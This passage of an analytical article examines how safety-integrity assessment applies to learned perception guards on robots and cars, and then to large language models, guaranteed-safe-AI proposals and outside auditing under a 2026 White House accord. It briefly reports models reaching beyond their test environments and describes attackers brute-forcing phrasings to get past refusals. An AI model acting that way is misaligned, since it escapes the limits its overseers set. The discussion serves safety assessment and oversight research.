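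| Evidence for the inputs | Calibration and known hardware failure rates | The error rate of a person detector on test images |

Engineers can write both rules formally and prove that a monitor enforces them. For the speed rule, the proof covers nearly everything that matters, because engineers know how to measure speed. The same is true of a limit on force. Yang and Wang list other rules of this kind, though they haven't tested them. For example, a robot's tool must never enter a forbidden zone, and an unmanned aircraft must stay within its corridor, as measured by satellite positioning and air pressure.

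The rule that the arm must not move at full speed when a person is within 1 m is just as precise, but applying it requires detecting the person. If a learned detector does this, the monitor has the same problem as the network it guards, because nobody can write a full specification for the detector either. If the detector misses one person in 50, the monitor will let the arm move at full speed near one person in 50, even if the monitor's logic has been proved correct.

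The manufacturer can avoid this by applying the speed rule at all times, which makes the arm slow even when nobody is there. Otherwise, the guard needs another way to detect people.

### A second network as the guard

One option is to add a second, different network and stop the machine if either detects a person. If each network misses 1 percent of people, multiplying the two rates gives a joint miss rate of 0.01² = 0.0001, or once in 10,000 encounters. However, shared training data can invalidate this calculation, as fog did for the two obstacle detectors.

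Suppose that the developers trained both on the same photographs, which contain no wheelchairs. Wheelchair users are 0.5 percent of the people the machine encounters, and each network overlooks 80 percent of them. It overlooks 0.6 percent of everyone else. Each network's overall miss rate is still about 1 percent:

0.005 × 0.8 + 0.995 × 0.006 ≈ 0.01

Even if their errors are independent within each group, both overlook the same person with probability:

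0.005 × 0.8² + 0.995 × 0.006² ≈ 0.0032

This is once in about 310 encounters, 32 times as often as simple multiplication would give. A third network trained on the same photographs would reduce the probability only to 0.0026. Almost all the remaining misses involve wheelchair users, and the developers may never notice this, since the test images probably come from the same collection.

According to *GURU* (2026), the main common-cause concern in digital nuclear control systems is software faults shared by every identical copy, and the established defence is diverse design. For AI, TR 5469 suggests using different teams, labelling rules, training data and sensors. It also suggests using simulation to demonstrate that redundant networks have no common causes of failure. Simulation can reveal some common causes, but if the simulator also lacks wheelchairs, it won't show whether the networks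 can detect them.

IEC 61508 allows some credit for redundancy. Kenexis explains that two elements with the same systematic capability (SC) together count as one grade higher if the function fails only when both have a fault and they are sufficiently independent. The chip maker Microchip notes that developers may apply this rule only once, so they can't combine four SC 1 elements to reach SC 3. The rule doesn't help with two networks whose developers can't justify even SC 1. IEC also provides a method for quantifying common-cause failures, but it covers hardware.

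Diversity is more promising if the second channel works on a different principle. If a laser scanner misses 1 percent of people for reasons unrelated to wheelchairs or anything else that causes the network to fail, the probability that both miss the same person returns to about 0.0001.

### Stopping for any obstacle

A laser scanner can also remove the need to identify people. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) built a guard for cars that determines only whether an obstacle exists. It processes the scanner's measurements with a geometric algorithm that involves no learning. In the four fatal crashes they surveyed, the car's software had either failed to detect an obstacle or ignored it.

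Bansal and colleagues derived a condition under which the algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x:

y ≥ ax + b

The constants a and b depend on the scanner. If a is 0.01 and b is 0.1 m, for example, the guard can detect a person lying on the road, 0.3 m high, from 20 m away. With the dry-road brakes described above, and ignoring the short interval between checks, the car can stop in 20 m from about 43 km/h, so the guarantee holds only up to about that speed. Someone still has to choose the height of the smallest obstacle that matters, although, as with the warehouse robot's protective stop, nobody has to define a person.

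In 2026, the group measured what this caution costs. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, made a driving network in CARLA ignore a parked obstacle by replaying its commands from an empty road. They ran each combination ten times:

| | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 | 10 |
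| Network with guard | 0 | 1 |
| Network with guard that knows the lanes | 0 | 7 |

The guard prevented every collision, but it also stopped the car for a harmless obstacle in nine runs out of ten. The simulation ended whenever the car stopped completely, whereas a real car might have continued after a delay. FAME raised no false alarms in ordinary driving but missed pedestrians that the network had misclassified. The scenarios differ too much to compare the rates directly.

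In a separate simulation, Bansal and colleagues also gave a route planner the locations of obstacles the guard had detected. The planner sometimes moved the car to another lane early enough to avoid an emergency stop, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs.

In the last row of the table, the guard gets its lane information from the driving network. Bansal and colleagues allow this only for functions that neither feed into obstacle detection nor depend on it, and they assume that the lane information is correct. They argue that a car with wrong lane information is dangerous anyway, so the guard's guarantee never covered that case. But in their test, one network finds both lanes and obstacles from the same sensor data, so a single cause could make both outputs wrong.

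The consequences could be serious. Suppose that both outputs are wrong, that the lane error alone causes an accident with probability 0.1, and that an obstacle missed by both the network and the guard does so with probability 0.9. If the wrong lanes mislead the guard half the time, their formula gives:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.1) ≈ 0.5

With the original guard, which ignores lanes, the probability would be 0.1. Bansal and colleagues call the additional risk marginal, but whether it is depends on how often both outputs are wrong at the same time.

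A manufacturer has strong reasons to accept such a compromise. If a guard needlessly stops a warehouse robot 20 times an hour for 30 seconds each, the robot loses a sixth of its working time. A SIL doesn't limit these stops, because it covers only dangerous failures. Yang and Wang warn that needless braking on a motorway can cause an accident. They saw no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, but that result is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 3.6 percent. At that rate, a car that met 50 such situations a day would brake needlessly almost twice a day. Developers can reduce needless stops by giving the guard more learned information, but they then have to justify that information to the assessor as part of the safety function.

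## Large language models and outside auditors

The guards on robots and cars work because engineers know which harm to prevent and can usually prevent it by stopping the machine. A large language model is a network trained on huge amounts of text to answer whatever a user types, and companies sell it for almost any purpose. One copy may be planning a holiday while another suggests a dose of medicine and a third works as an agent, carrying out tasks by running programs and using websites. An engineer trying to claim a SIL for such a model would get stuck at nearly every step.

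### Where a SIL claim stalls

A safety claim has to start with a hazard. Suppose the owner of the storage tank asks a language model how full the tank may get before the cut-off closes the inlet, and the answer is too high. The tank could overflow, whereas the same answer in a student's homework would harm nobody. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer then at the security company Trail of Bits, made this argument in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023). General-purpose models have no defined operating conditions, and each of their many applications has its own hazards, so nobody can assess a model's risk apart from a particular application. Khlaaf also distinguishes safety from alignment with the developers' intentions, since a model can do what its developers intended and still cause harm.

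Khlaaf proposes defining an operational design domain for each use. The tank's owner could restrict the model to questions about one plant, asked by trained operators and answered from the plant's own manuals. Engineers could then work out what harm a wrong answer might cause and set a SIL for the function that prevents it. The SIL claim would not carry over to a hospital that uses the same model. A railway camera can detect that an image is too dark and therefore outside its domain, but a chat window that accepts any question has no domain boundary to check questions against.

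Developers can name some hazards without knowing how a model will be used. For example, a model might help someone make a nerve agent, and the safety function would then be refusal. Developers must also estimate how often people will make serious attempts. Suppose society would tolerate one such attack in 20,000 years, or 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year, and every failure to refuse a serious attempt leads to an attack. An expert who expects one attempt a year would let refusal fail on 5 × 10⁻⁵ of attempts, which is SIL 4, while an expert who expects one in 1,000 years would accept 5 × 10⁻², which is SIL 1. Plant owners can settle this kind of disagreement by checking how often tanks have overfilled. Nobody has comparable records for nerve agents, and a more capable model might attract more attempts.

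Attackers also undermine the idea of a fixed failure probability. Ladkin and Littlewood compared a program's inputs to blind draws from an urn, but an attacker can keep trying inputs until one works. If one phrasing in a million gets past a model's refusal, the failure probability is 10⁻⁶ for a person who asks once. An attacker whose program tries three million phrasings has a 95 percent chance of finding one that works, and can then reuse it or share it.

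Large language models can easily accumulate the operating hours that are hard for railways to accumulate. A model with a million conversations in progress at any time would reach the 3 × 10⁸ hours needed for SIL 4 in under two weeks. But the calculation requires somebody to notice every dangerous failure, and the company sees only the conversation, so it doesn't learn whether, for example, a user took the wrong dose of a medicine.

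Companies also release new versions of a model every few months, and between releases they may change the filters, tools or standing instructions that accompany each conversation. Each change restarts the count of failure-free hours. New hours take days to collect but much longer to evaluate. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Under TR 5469, an assessor would probably have to put an unrestricted model in class III, for which no adequate methods are known.

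### Easy questions and the SIL 1 limit

Even with a measured error rate, an assessor would have to decide what counts as one demand. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four closely related versions. On a single try, the best five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly. When a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all four versions of a question, the same five averaged 86 percent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4 percent.

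A low-demand SIL 1 function may fail on at most 10 percent of demands. The models fail 2 to 4 percent of the time if each answer counts as a demand, which is within the SIL 1 band, but about 14 percent of the time if each group counts as one, which exceeds the limit.

The comparison is only an illustration, because a miscounted mug isn't a dangerous failure and an exam question isn't a demand on a safety function. The questions also aren't a random sample of real use. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the failure rates are probably higher than for ordinary easy questions. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, so a text-only application might do better, and one that relies on a camera might do worse.

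The exam also leaves out agents, whose mistakes can build up. If an agent gets each step right 98 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it completes twenty steps without a mistake only 67 percent of the time. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) therefore want engineers to assess the whole system an agent works in, including its tools and the consequences of its actions. Like Khlaaf, they don't regard trustworthiness as a fixed property of a model.

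### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

Some researchers hope to replace such measurements with proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't, in a form that other people can check.

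One of the paper's many co-authors, Clark Barrett, also helped to build Reluplex, and Bak and Tran's study of ACAS Xu has all three parts on a small scale:

| Part | ACAS Xu study | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Two aircraft, one flying straight at constant speed | Everything the agent can affect, including how people react |
| Safety specification | Never within 500 feet horizontally without vertical separation | No serious harm |
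| Verifier | A program that works backwards from collisions | A program that checks a proof or bound |

A language model could write a short program to control a power station, for example, and the verifier would have to check only that program. Nobody would necessarily have to prove anything about the model's own weights, which matters because the largest language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, while the largest network in the 2026 verification competition had 138 million. This approach resembles the Simplex architecture, in which the complex component can remain unproved.

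### Objections to guaranteed safety

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), doubts that anyone can build an adequate world model for the most serious threats. To prove that a new molecule is harmless, for instance, engineers would need a model of the human body that predicts the molecule's effect on everyone exposed to it. They would also need to measure the starting conditions, such as each person's health, in more detail than is possible.

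Defenders of the proposal reply that a world model can be incomplete if it allows for every possibility where it can't predict what will happen. Bak and Tran could have let the intruder turn at any moment instead of always flying straight, and a successful proof would then cover every real pilot. But no such proof can succeed against a faster intruder that may steer towards the other aircraft. A world model that allows for everything may leave the verifier unable to approve any useful action.

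Bengio, Cohen and colleagues developed a less extreme version in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). Their method weights many hypotheses about the world by the evidence and blocks an action if any sufficiently plausible hypothesis predicts too much harm. Suppose one hypothesis has a weight of 90 percent and predicts no harm from opening a valve, while another has a weight of 10 percent and predicts a 50 percent chance of an explosion. The average risk is 5 percent, but a cautious guard would act on the second hypothesis and keep the valve closed. The method protects people only if one of the hypotheses is close enough to the truth. A guard that takes less plausible hypotheses into account blocks more harmless actions, much as the laser-scanner guard kept stopping for obstacles in the next lane.

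Another objection is that nobody can formalise harm. Engineers can write "the voltage stays within 5 percent of its normal value" as a formula, but not "the answer doesn't mislead a frightened patient". Advocates reply that a useful specification needn't contain all human values, only limits strict enough to prevent the worst outcomes. This reply is convincing for a power grid, where most dangers involve physical quantities, but much less so for a general-purpose assistant, which can cause harm just by persuading somebody to stop taking their medicine.

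Dickson's most basic objection is that a proof is about symbols and can't guarantee anything about the physical world. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that their guarantees are relative to the world model. They argue that people can examine an explicit model and correct it, whereas the assumptions inside a trained network are hidden. That is a real advantage, but it limits how much a strong bound is worth. Suppose a verifier proves that the probability of disaster is at most 10⁻⁶ according to the model, and an assessor thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the model is seriously wrong. In the worst case, the overall probability is:

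0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01

Improving the proof would hardly change this result. A larger change would require the assessor to become more confident in the world model, and the proof provides no evidence for that model.

Progress since 2024 has been uneven. The British research agency ARIA funded Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple. Its proposed applications included energy networks and telecommunications, where engineers already have mathematical models. AI has advanced furthest in proof itself. By November 2026, as Kelly and colleagues note, it had contributed to a formally verified advance on the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid flow, and the generalised Riemann hypothesis had been formalised in the proof language Lean. Mathematicians had stated these problems precisely long before, but nobody has written a comparable statement of what a general-purpose agent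 must not do. Al-Refai and colleagues surveyed agents in power systems, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing, and communication networks, and found little integration of formal verification with runtime monitoring in any of the four fields.

### What auditors check under the White House accord

Companies that develop the most capable models are about to hire outside auditors anyway. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's preferred term for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

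- internal controls that monitor each model's capabilities and alignment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks these controls and makes sure that somebody fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from all of them

The accord is voluntary and creates no regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on dates with the government in December. They have until 31 December 2026 to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The schedule sets no date for the auditors to finish.

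*US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) quotes the auditor's task as assessing "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". In safety engineering terms, this is closer to verification than to validation. If a company intends its filter to block 95 percent of requests for help with chemical weapons, and the filter blocks 960 of the 1,000 requests an auditor submits, the control is operating as intended even though 40 requests got through. An assessor under IEC 61508 would also have to ask whether 95 percent was an adequate requirement, by comparing it with the tolerable risk.

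| | Assessment under IEC 61508 | Audit under the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A safety function, or a component intended for one | A company's controls, monitoring and detection |
| Criteria | A published standard and a target derived from the risk | What the company intends, with minimum internal standards to follow |
| Independence | Minimum depends on the SIL and the consequences of failure | Independent and external, hired by the company |
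| Result | Recommendation to accept, accept with qualifications or reject | Report to a committee of the board |

Manufacturers choose and pay their certification bodies, as AI companies choose and pay their outside auditors, and both certification under IEC 61508 and these audits are optional. An auditor from outside the company who reports to independent directors could be as free to criticise as a TÜV inspector. But a TÜV inspector can refuse a certificate by citing a clause that the manufacturer didn't write. An auditor whose main criterion is the company's own intention has less to cite in support of an objection.

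The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which could eventually provide shared criteria. One aim of the accord is already fairly concrete, which is that companies ensure their models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. According to Mascellino, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which models reached beyond their test environments. "Unintended" is too vague for a formal specification, but engineers can specify that a test computer must never send data to an address outside an approved list. Conventional software can enforce this rule, developers can prove parts of that software correct, and an auditor can try to break it. As with the robot arm's speed limit, nobody has to understand the neural network to apply the rule. However, the rule doesn't help with an agent that needs the open internet to do its work.

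### Proposed tiers and rules for auditors

Several proposals would grade AI systems or their audits more formally. Al-Refai and colleagues outline a path towards an assurance framework for agents, modelled on the graded certification of aircraft and cars. They argue that power engineers and network engineers face the same problems under different names, so one framework could serve both. It would still have to set its limits separately for each application, since a delay that is acceptable in a data centre might be dangerous in a power grid.

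*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes bands from 0 (unacceptable) to 4 (excellent) in eight areas, including safety, robustness and human oversight. It reports the areas separately so that high capability can't compensate for poor safety. A system that takes unsafe actions at a rate of 20 percent or more gets a safety band of 0, whatever its other safety results.

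These bands look like SILs but are assigned in the opposite direction. Engineers derive a SIL from a hazard and then look for equipment that meets it, whereas Raza and colleagues convert test results into a grade. A system that takes unsafe actions 15 percent of the time wouldn't automatically get a 0, although 15 percent is above even the SIL 1 limit for low-demand functions. The two figures measure different things, but the gap shows why a plant owner couldn't use such a band in place of a SIL. Raza and colleagues exclude robots and real-time control from their framework and don't intend it to replace legal conformity assessment.

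*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes grading the audit instead of the model. Its four AI Assurance Levels range from an audit of limited duration to continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A higher level means that the auditor has better grounds for the conclusion, not that the model fails less often, so a model audited at the highest level could still turn out to be dangerous. Assigning a level doesn't require the missing demand rate, and readers of an audit report could tell from the level how much the auditor was able to see.

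Auditors themselves have asked for rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a large loophole in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a technology auditor similarly argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Desai's company sells accredited AI assurance, so strict entry requirements would probably help its business. The concern is still reasonable, since AI companies, like robot makers, could look for the auditor most willing to approve their systems.

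A Californian bill introduced in 2025, SB 813, went further. Its original version would have had the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models a defence in some injury lawsuits. The state could have withdrawn a designation, which would have given certifiers a reason to be careful. But the legal defence would have made certificates valuable to developers before anyone had agreed how safe a general-purpose model must be. The attorney general would have had no tolerable failure rate against which to judge each organisation's criteria.
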